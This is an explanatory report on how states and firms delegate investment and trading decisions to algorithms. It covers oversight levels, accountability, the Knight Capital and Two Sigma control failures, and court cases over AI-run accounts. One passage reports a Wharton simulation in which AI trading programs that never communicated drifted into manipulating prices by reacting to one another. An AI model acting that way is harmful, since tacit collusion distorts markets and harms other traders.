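# Algorithms in strategic and investment decisions by states and corporations: accountability, oversight and appeal

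## What is being delegated to algorithms, and what accountability requires

An algorithmic decision is a choice that software makes, or shapes so strongly that people add little to it. The software may follow fixed rules, a statistical model or a large language model (an AI system, such as ChatGPT, that is trained on text and answers written requests). Some of these decisions are routine, like a bank's answer to one loan applicant. Companies and states also delegate strategic decisions to software, which commit an organisation's money or force, or set its direction. Outsiders rarely see these strategic decisions being made, and it is often unclear who could object to them.

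On 1 July 2024, the American hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates opened a fund that relies mainly on machine learning, software that derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer, to make investment decisions. Basak (2024) reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* that the fund began with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, after a trial since late 2023 with about $100 million of the firm's main fund, Pure Alpha. In an undated risk statement, Bridgewater explains that its "artificial investment associate" generates the investment logic and the strategy implements it. The firm also warns that the output will "inevitably" contain some error, possibly a material amount.

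Greg Jensen, the co-chief investment officer who runs the fund, said at the launch that staff would still help with risk management, acquiring data and executing trades. Investors often asked him how he would keep the machine from getting out of control. He described more specific limits himself, saying that large language models hallucinate (produce convincing but false statements) and have no grasp of greed, fear or likely cause and effect.

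### Three decisions inside one sale

Suppose a pension fund sells all two million of its shares in a mining company. The board decided that the fund should get out of coal. Somebody chose to sell this company's shares this month. And somebody, or more likely a program, worked out how many shares to sell per minute, on which exchange and at what lowest price, to avoid driving the price down.

Trade execution, investment choice and strategy differ in how easily a firm can judge the results of delegating them. A firm can judge a trade's execution the same day by comparing the price it got with the market price. Choosing an investment takes longer to judge, since a sale that looks foolish after a month may turn out to be wise after two years. Strategy is harder still to judge because it determines what counts as success, and a board can't tell from the share price whether it was right to leave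 coal. Bridgewater's fund delegates the choice of investments, while people still set its aim. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by the state) has gone further and given an AI system a vote on its board.

### Four levels of human involvement

In May 2026 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. It is non-binding, and according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026) it applies to every type of AI system, from older machine learning to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists four levels of human involvement. Applied to the mining shares, they look like this:

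| Level | How the sale comes about | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The software only advises. The manager can sell everything, sell half or ignore the advice, and she places any order herself. | The fund keeps the shares. |
| Human in the loop | The software prepares the order and sends it only after the manager approves. | The fund keeps the shares. |
| Human on the loop | The software announces the order and sends it at 3 p.m. unless the manager stops it. | The fund sells at 3 p.m. |
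| Human out of the loop | The software sends the order. The manager may read about it in the evening report. | The fund sells. |

The right-hand column matters most. A firm can move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" without changing the model, only what happens when the manager doesn't respond. If she is ill or has forty other alerts on her screen, a sale that would once have been blocked now goes through. The step from "in control" to "in the loop" is smaller but still matters, because the manager now only approves or rejects an existing order instead of working out what to do with the shares.

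The levels describe what people are permitted to do, but not how much attention they give each decision. A manager who approves 300 orders in a four-hour afternoon has 48 seconds for each. She is formally in the loop, but the software may well be deciding, especially given automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation even when the evidence before them contradicts it. IOSCO itself raises this problem and adds that some overseers may be unable to oversee certain processes adequately.

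A single sale can also involve several levels of delegation. The board may decide to leave coal without using software, a manager may approve the sale of a particular holding, and an execution program may then split up the order without human supervision. So when an institution says it keeps a human in the loop, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does for sales prompted by AI screening, it is useful to ask which step the human is involved in.

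### Where algorithms already decide

The best figures on how much firms delegate to algorithms come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous.

The regulators published a new survey in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, as DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The earlier 2% figure was a share of AI uses rather than of firms, so the matching percentages are not evidence that autonomy has stood still.

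The middle of the range shows much more delegation than the 2% figure does. DIGIT reports that 46% of firms have agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that need human approval only for certain actions. For any action an agent may take without approval, the human is at best on the loop.

The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, so the rise in firms using AI from 75% to 86% is only a rough guide to the trend. The share of firms using AI also doesn't show how concentrated that use is. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten largest users account for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that matter most to the business.

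Firms remain cautious about letting AI agents trade. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to within a year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 凤凰网财经, relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. But a count of AI agents probably leaves out conventional programs that split large orders by fixed rules, though these may sell shares all day without human approval. The survey also provides little information about systematic hedge funds, which have let computer models pick their positions for decades. Banks and insurers made up 87 of the 118 respondents in 2024.

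Bridgewater's presence on that list seems inconsistent with the firm's own description of the fund. The most likely explanation is that the software chooses what to hold and people can intervene before the fund trades, which would fit the jobs Jensen said staff would keep. The firm's risk statement leaves open whether those people approve each position (in the loop) or step in only when something looks wrong (on the loop).

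By late September 2026 the fund had grown to over $4.5 billion, a little over 4% of the roughly $102 billion Bridgewater manages, and had gained 16.4% since January. These figures come from a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. Over about the same months, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 11.5%, the average hedge fund gained 7.25%, and Pure Alpha, Bridgewater's flagship, gained 18.4%. Since late 2023, a period that includes the small trial, the AI fund has returned 13.2% a year. That is a respectable record, but it covers less than three years, which is too short to show whether the software chooses better than Bridgewater's people do.

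Regulators expect firms to delegate more. In its Mills Review of July 2026, the FCA described firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, with the risk shifting from harm inside one firm to harm across the financial system. In a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said she expects agents to devise and execute trading strategies. She also doubted that firms could rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does, as Banking Exchange reported in *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. If she is right, responsibility cannot rest only with the manager who approves an agent's actions.

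### What accountability requires

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out in November 2026 that the problem of holding agents accountable is older than computers, since people have always delegated to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own. A pension fund can sack a trader or sue a broker, but a program loses nothing when it is switched off, so only a person or an organisation can bear the consequences of its decisions.

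Oversight is distinct from responsibility. It consists of the arrangements by which someone monitors, limits or stops a decision system. A technician who can stop the mining sale has oversight of it but may not be responsible for it. The chief executive may be responsible for the sale without knowing that it is under way.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that officials at the Bank of England and IOSCO consider it inadequate to have people check individual outputs of generative AI (systems that produce text and other content). They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process. Their argument is good, because a manager who sees one order at a time will not notice that the model has been selling every mid-sized company in one country. The same problem can also arise between firms.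 In a simulation at the Wharton School, which 凤凰网财经 also describes, AI trading programs that never communicated could still drift into manipulating prices by responding to one another's moves. Someone checking those trades one at a time might have found nothing to stop.

In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most firms named three or more accountable persons or bodies. Executives were named at 72% of firms, developers and data scientists at 64%, and the business users of the system at 57%. When so many are accountable, each can blame another. Bridgewater instead gave each of its three investment chiefs a specific area in 2024, "with the goal of personal accountability", according to an article summarised on its website. Jensen got Pure Alpha and the AI fund. The firm therefore knows to ask Jensen about these, but the arrangement gives outsiders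 no way to question him.

In October 2026, four British regulators, including the FCA, stated that the autonomy of a personal AI agent does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The Financial Policy Committee still saw a need for clarity about liability when autonomous AI is involved in fraud or error, according to HeadTopics' German-language digest, *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*.

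Contestability is the ability of someone affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. A refused loan applicant is clearly affected. The mining sale may affect the pensioners, the mining company and its workers, but it is far from obvious that each of them should be able to reverse an investment decision. If the fund gave the company every reason for selling but no way to correct a mistake in the fund's data, the company would have an explanation but no means of appeal.

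In full human review, a person examines a decision and has the information, time and authority to change it. If any of these is missing, the review is only a formality. For example, a compliance officer who sees the model's output but not the data behind it can confirm that a sale followed procedure, but cannot judge whether the sale was a mistake.

A system is explainable to the extent that the reasons for its output can be given in terms a person can check. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, lists explainability separately from accountability and human oversight in its June 2026 list of 12 practices, set out in Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The separation is sensible because a firm can do well on one and badly on the others.

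### Three sources of opacity

Sometimes nobody can explain why a model gave a particular answer, even with full access to the model. In 2024, 81% of firms using AI applied some explainability method, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. For example, a model might score how urgently the pension fund should sell, using the mining company's debt and the tone of news about it. The score is 20 with neither input, 50 with debt alone, 30 with news alone, and 80 with both. Debt therefore adds 30 points if it is included first and 50 if it is included after news, an average of 40. News adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included after debt, an average of 20. These averages are the Shapley values, and together they account for the whole rise from 20 to 80.

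The manager now knows that debt counted twice as much as news, but not whether the debt figure is out of date or whether high debt is a good reason to sell a mine. In the same 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, so the spread of these tools offers only limited reassurance.

Secrecy is a different obstacle, in which somebody could explain the system but chooses not to, in order to protect a trading advantage or a product. Bridgewater declined to comment on its fund when the fund launched. Secrecy can also affect a firm that buys its AI from a supplier. Lewis Silkin report that in the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, and 24% did for systems from outside. For the outside systems that mattered most, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Some of the gap between in-house and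 outside systems must come from complexity, but 34% of firms also named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI. If a fund's supplier never explained the system to it, the fund cannot explain it to the mining company.

Some decisions cannot be reconstructed because nobody kept a record. To retrace an AI-assisted sale, an investigator needs the version of the model, the input data or written request, the output, and a note of who approved it and when. Running the system again is a poor substitute because the supplier may have updated the model since, and generative systems can answer the same request differently on different days. Only around half of the firms in the 2026 survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. IOSCO has made record-keeping one of the subjects of its next review of industry practice, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's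 *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). Record-keeping deserves this attention because records that were never made cannot be recovered later, even if researchers find better ways to interpret a model or a court orders its owner to disclose it.

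## Knight Capital and Two Sigma: failures of control at automated trading firms

Trading firms let software send orders without a person's approval long before AI agents existed. They control the software by limiting what it may send to the market, keeping a way to switch it off, and setting rules about who may change it. These controls failed at two American firms. In 2012, abandoned code at the broker Knight Capital traded shares for 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. At the hedge fund firm Two Sigma, a researcher allegedly altered live investment models for almost two years.

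### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Other brokers sent it their customers' orders, and a Knight program called SMARS split these into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. If a customer wanted 5,000 shares and no exchange had more than 1,000 on offer, SMARS would send several small orders and stop once it had bought 5,000.

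The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated what went wrong. Its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) settled the case, and Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble started with Power Peg, a feature of SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a running count of the shares already bought to determine when to stop. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but the fault had no effect for seven years because nobody was using the feature.

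In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would open on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS but missed the last. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. The same flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

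At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no counter, so it kept trading after the customers' orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order.

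Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders now triggered it there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so some other traders got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

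### What an automatic stop would have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of $10.2 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, an automatic stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

Knight's losses probably did not build up evenly. Knight lost the money on the positions it was left holding, so the loss depended on their size and the cost of exiting them. Removing the good code from seven servers probably made the positions grow faster later on. If so, Knight lost less than average in the first five minutes, and an early stop would have saved more than $409 million.

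A limit on position size could have blocked orders much sooner. Knight's systems put the unexplained trades into a holding account, the "33 Account", which had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

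Senior staff saw positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. They were watching a monitoring program called PMON, which showed positions but not the limits on them, so the viewer had to know each limit by heart. PMON sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The 33 Account also held trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new positions had come from. Knight's staff were formally on the loop, meaning they could step in while the software ran, but they had poor information and no procedure for stopping it.

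Knight already had an automatic stop that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they lost too much. Its compliance department had also reviewed the firm's controls before the event, but mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

An earlier incident had given Knight reason to check its systems more closely. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill when real trading began on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only the same problem from recurring, without considering whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

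### Pre-trade limits, kill switches and the chief executive's signature

The case against Knight was the first the SEC brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010 (SEC, 2013). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or that give their customers such access.

Its main tool is the pre-trade limit, a test that an order must pass before it leaves the firm. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed a set credit or capital threshold, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. If a broker allows a customer $50 million of exposure and the customer has used $49.5 million, the broker's system should refuse an order for another $1 million, however good the trade looks. The broker must keep these financial limits under its direct and exclusive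 control, so it cannot leave them to the customer whose program is trading.

A kill switch stops a program altogether, which is useful because a faulty program can keep sending orders small enough to pass every test. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The guidance matters as much as the switch, because SMARS carried 1% or more of all trading in listed American shares, and a technician without clear authority to turn off something that important will naturally try to repair it first.

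The rule also makes senior management accountable for the controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, explains that a broker must review its controls at least once a year, and that its chief executive must then certify that they comply with the rule. According to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, this certification should be based on periodic tests of the controls.

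In March 2012, less than five months before the disaster, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have stated that the firm's controls complied, but the chief executive did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar mistake.

The SEC counted the certificate's wording as a violation, but better wording would not have helped, because the chief executive and the eight employees all believed that Knight complied. The chief executive would have signed a correctly worded certificate, and it would have been false. A regulator can use a signature to identify whom to question, but a signature can't make up for a review that never considered the most dangerous system.

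The signature did not lead to any personal penalty in this case either. The SEC acted only against the company, which it censured, fined $12 million and ordered to hire an independent consultant. On 1 August, Knight had lost that amount about every 70 seconds on average. Its own losses gave it a far stronger incentive to improve its controls than the fine did.

PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the regulator's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year complying with the rule, plus about $20,500 on hardware and software. The industry total is roughly $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost in one morning. The estimate concerns paperwork, so it may well leave out much of the engineering cost.

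Firms that have limits do not always set them sensibly. FINRA (2025) reported on its recent inspections in December 2025. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, it found firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and no record of why they had chosen them. At its average pace, Knight's software would have taken more than half an hour to reach a $5 billion threshold. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* adds that FINRA expects firms to document any changes they make to limits during the day. This closes a loophole, since a limit does little if traders can raise it whenever they reach it.

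In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, as Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) explains. Rule 15c3-5 refers to Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the SEC would probably have to reword that exemption. The pre-trade limits and the chief executive's certificate that Rule 15c3-5 requires do not depend on Rule 611.

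In the European Union, the detailed requirements are in RTS 6, a set of technical standards under the investment markets law MiFID II. After a flash crash (a sudden, steep fall in prices) hit Nordic markets in 2022, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, and national authorities examined how well firms applied pre-trade controls, as Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* recounts. ESMA (2026) followed up in February with a briefing for national supervisors that covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing, the outsourcing of trading systems and, briefly, AI. The briefing is not binding, and firms need not explain departures from it, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises them to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

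Under ESMA's interpretation, a firm also can't escape these rules by having a person approve its orders. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) gives the legal definition, under which trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order. A program that only chooses which exchange to send the order to does not count. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports ESMA's view that trading that meets this definition remains algorithmic even where humans intervene. For example, if a program decides how many mining shares a fund should sell and a manager approves the order, it is still algorithmic trading.

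### The altered models at Two Sigma

Two Sigma manages about $85 billion. *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times in September 2026, describes how the firm's computers search share prices and other data for patterns that help predict where markets will move. Researchers build the forecasting models, and the firm uses the forecasts to decide what to buy and sell for its clients.

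A trading model's parameters are numbers that govern how it behaves, such as how much weight it gives to last week's price. Two Sigma kept some models' parameters in a database. Staff warned that many employees had unrestricted access to it and so could change how approved models traded. The firm waited four years, until 2023, to deal with the problem, according to the SEC's findings as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

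In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma had settled charges of breaching its fiduciary duties, the legal duties of care and loyalty it owes its clients. The market access rule did not apply because it covers brokers and dealers, and the SEC charged Two Sigma as an investment adviser.

The researcher is Jian Wu, a former senior vice president. In a civil case summarised in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly changed at least 14 models that he had created or helped create. He had told the firm that these models made unique forecasts, but after his changes they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

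Copying even a good forecast from one model to another changes how much the firm buys. Suppose a fund averages the forecasts of five models and buys $10 million of a share for every percentage point of the average predicted rise. One model predicts a rise of 5% and the other four predict no change, so the average is 1% and the fund buys $10 million. If somebody then alters one of the four to copy the optimistic model, the average becomes 2% and the fund buys $20 million, although nobody has learned anything new about the share. Two Sigma's real method is surely more complicated, but the SEC alleges that the firm similarly traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended.

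A pre-trade limit would be unlikely to catch this, because an order for $20 million is well within the means of a large fund, its price is normal and it duplicates no other order. The copied model also does well as long as the original does, which would explain how such changes could raise their author's pay. Wu earned $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022.

### Who gained, who lost and what became of Wu

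The altered models made money for some clients and lost it for others. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* reports that Two Sigma attributed $170 million of client losses and $450 million of unintended gains to the changes, with some of the gains in funds in which its own employees invest. On those figures, the changes produced a net gain of $280 million, so anyone who looked only at the firm's total results would have had little reason to investigate.

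A firm that owes a duty to each client cannot make up for one client's loss with another's gain, so the total across clients is the wrong measure. Offsetting losses this way is especially awkward when employees are among those who gained. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate violation of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule.

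Wu denies responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions". He also said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

The SEC's case against Two Sigma gives this defence some support. If many employees could edit the parameters and often did, a change made without approval is weak evidence of fraud. But in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. If true, these claims would be hard to explain as ordinary practice.

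Prosecutors announced the indictment on 11 September 2025. It charges Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. He was a fugitive at the time, and no court had tested the allegations. Prosecutors also want to seize his Manhattan apartment, and the SEC wants to bar him from working for an investment adviser.

### Which controls would have worked

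Although the two failures unfolded at different speeds, both firms were running something they had not approved. Knight had an old version of the code on one of its servers, and Two Sigma had altered parameters in its database. Limits on orders address only the effects of such a change, and only if those effects are large and sudden. Controls on the changes themselves could have helped both firms.

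| Control | Knight's old code | Two Sigma's altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A firm-wide capital limit could have blocked the orders early on. | Little help, because the orders looked normal. |
| Kill switch | It would have capped the loss as soon as someone used it. | Useful only once the firm knew which models to stop. |
| Second person's approval | A second technician could have spotted the missed server. | A reviewer could have refused the changes, if the database had required approval. |
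| Comparing the live version with the approved one | It would have exposed the eighth server before trading began. | It would have exposed each altered parameter. |

Comparing versions takes little effort. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of each file on a server, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. At Knight, the fingerprint from one of the eight servers would have differed from the rest. Two Sigma could have compared its live parameters with the approved set every night. The people being checked must not be able to change the comparison, because a researcher who can edit both the parameters and the approved set can make them match.

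Strict control over changes can delay urgent fixes. If a data supplier sends faulty prices, a researcher may need to adjust a model immediately, and a weekly committee would be too slow to approve it. A firm can allow urgent changes and still record who made them, alert a second person at once and reverse them unless that person agrees. This lets researchers act quickly without allowing hundreds of people to change live models unnoticed.

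Approval also depends on honest tests. If Wu used misleading data, as prosecutors allege, a reviewer could have approved a bad model in good faith. To prevent that, someone else would have had to test the model on data Wu had not chosen. Comparing its forecasts with those of the firm's other models, before release and every month afterwards, would probably have revealed the copying as well. Knight needed a similar check. The SEC noted that the firm did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. On 1 August, that comparison would have shown that SMARS had sent out millions of orders after receiving 212.

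FINRA also requires people at American brokers who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it. Registration can help regulators identify who is responsible for an algorithm or a change to it, but it doesn't show whether someone has changed the algorithm recently.

### Who could have noticed, and how clients found out

At Knight, the people who received the 97 emails had almost an hour and a half to act, and senior staff saw the 33 Account growing. Outsiders could see share prices jumping but could not tell why or do anything about Knight's software. Traders who got worse prices received none of the fine, which went to the US Treasury.

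Two Sigma's own staff were best placed to notice the open database, and some of them did report it. It is less clear why management took four years to fix it. The firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, had fallen out, and in March 2023 Two Sigma reported their disagreements as a material risk that was affecting research and engineering projects. According to Hindustan Times, Overdeck ran the researchers who designed the models, while Siegel's engineers built the systems underneath. A database of model parameters involves both areas. Wu blamed the feud for the weak controls, which is plausible as part of the explanation, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

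The whistleblower violation seems more serious because, when a flaw can't be seen from outside the firm, others may learn of it only if employees are free to go to the regulator.

In January 2023 an anonymous user of the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu posted a chart of a trading researcher's pay, which rose to $23.5 million for 2022. The post went viral, and readers guessed that its author worked at Two Sigma. Our Town Downtown reports a widespread belief that the post began Wu's downfall, though this is closer to gossip than evidence. Two Sigma suspended Wu in August 2023.

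Clients learned from Two Sigma in October 2023 that an employee's changes to its models had caused losses. This was almost two years after the first change that the SEC attributes to Wu. Clients could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, because their statements showed what a fund earned but not what it would have earned under the approved models, and only Two Sigma had the records needed to calculate the difference. The affected clients got their money back because the firm investigated itself and repaid them while under a regulator's scrutiny.

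Clients can also take their money elsewhere. Large clients have withdrawn from Two Sigma, including Wisconsin's pension fund, which did so during the long dispute between the founders. Even so, a spokeswoman for the firm said in 2026 that it was managing more money than ever.

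## Tyndaris and Quoine: who answers in court for an algorithm's trades

Knight bore its own losses, and Two Sigma repaid its clients while the SEC was investigating. If a firm refuses to pay for its software's losses, whoever lost the money has to sue, and the court has to apply law developed for agreements and mistakes made by people. In London, an investor who lost about $22 million on an AI-run account accused the manager of misdescribing the system. In Singapore, a cryptocurrency exchange cancelled trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price, and the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered when no person had known about the trades.

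### The Valentine's Day trade

In 2017 the Monaco investment manager Tyndaris agreed to run an account for MMWWVWM (VWM). Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), by lawyers who had read the court pleadings, says VWM wanted trading without human intervention, to keep out emotion and bias. An AI system on a supercomputer called K1 would read live news and social media, predict the markets' mood and generate the signals for every trade. Tyndaris told VWM that it had tested K1 extensively on past data and in live conditions.

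Live trading began in December 2017, and VWM's notional investment (its market exposure, not the cash it paid in) peaked at $2.5 billion. On some days K1 detected no strong trend and made no trades.

On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the index. New figures then showed that American inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index fell before recovering within hours. The fall triggered the account's 1.4% stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses. According to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*, the fund lost $20.5 million on the sale.

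Unlike Knight, which had no automatic stop on the program that ruined it, VWM had one that worked. VWM's lawyers called the level at which it was set "crude and inappropriate".

VWM demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris then sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do.

The two sides settled in May 2020, shortly before the trial (Collyer Bristow, *How has AI impacted litigation?*, 2025). Lawyers still cite a 2020 Commercial Court judgment when they refer to the case, but no court ruled on how K1 worked, what Tyndaris had said about it or who should bear the loss.

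### Why VWM sued over promises

To win a claim about the trade itself, VWM would have had to show that a careful manager would not have made it. The loss alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since the index fell on news that was not available to K1 when it placed the order. VWM would also have had to show why K1 predicted a rise and why it was careless to rely on that prediction. A model that draws on many news stories and social media posts may not produce a reason that an expert witness can check. VWM had also asked for an account without human intervention, so it could hardly complain that nobody overruled K1.

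The pleadings raised the question of whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent manager, but misrepresentation is much easier to prove. VWM had to show that Tyndaris made a false statement of fact, and that VWM relied on it when signing and lost money as a result. The evidence for this is in emails, presentations, test records and the memories of the people who were present.

The stop-loss is an example. Li, the investor behind VWM, claimed that Tyndaris had told him K1 would use its own "deep-learning capability" to set the level each day. Costa, who had dealt with him for Tyndaris, denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. Mattes, whose company developed K1, said in an interview that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses. A judge could choose between these accounts without knowing why K1 expected the S&P 500 to rise that morning.

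Suing over the promise can also recover more money. If the only fault was a badly chosen stop-loss, VWM could recover only what a better one would have saved. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the investor where it would have been if it had never signed, so VWM could try to recover all its losses.

An honest statement of what a system is planned to do is usually not a misrepresentation just because the plan has not yet succeeded, whereas a claim about what the system can do today may be false when made. Li said he had expected K1 to trade at the best moments throughout the day, whereas it made at most one trade, in the morning. Costa's lawyers replied that he had described trading on several signals as an eventual ambition.

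Simmons & Simmons also thought a manager was unlikely, in the short term, to impress a court by arguing that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the manager and the loss. The firm added that customers could hold a manager accountable even for a system bought or licensed from someone else.

### Where misrepresentation claims fail

A seller who says little is hard to sue for misrepresentation. In December 2025 a federal court in California ruled for Stem, an energy technology company whose shareholders had sued over its descriptions of its Athena software. Bloomberg Law's *Stem Beats Investor Lawsuit Over SPAC Merger, Automation Claims* (2025) reports that Stem had described certain functions as automated, but the shareholders could not identify any words that would lead a reasonable investor to think they were exclusively automated. A former chief executive's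 remark about a "human-in-the-loop" therefore didn't contradict Stem's descriptions. Investors also have little to sue over when a company explicitly warns them, as Bridgewater did about errors in its model's output.

Claimants must also prove that they relied on the statement. In a case about TerraUSD, a digital token that was supposed to stay worth one US dollar, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2026) required each buyer to prove that they had read a source of the misleading statements, relied on it and lost money as a result. This is manageable for a single large client like VWM with a file of messages from the manager, but much harder for thousands of small investors who only partly remember what they read on a website.

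A 2025 ruling by the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, makes reliance somewhat easier to prove. Hausfeld's *Commercial Disputes Year in Review 2025* explains that a victim of deceit need not have consciously noticed the statement, as long as it caused a false belief that played a real and substantial part in the victim's decision. The ruling does not bind English courts, but Hausfeld expects it to be highly persuasive there.

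The meaning of reliance is less clear when the deceived party also uses a machine. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* discusses an English case in which the tax authority SKAT sought to recover refunds it said it had paid because of false statements. SKAT's largely automated system paid any claim that arrived in the correct form. The employee who processed the claims did not have to analyse the statements in them, so the court found that SKAT could not establish human reliance. The appeal is due in March 2027. An investor who uses software to choose funds based on their marketing could face the same difficulty.

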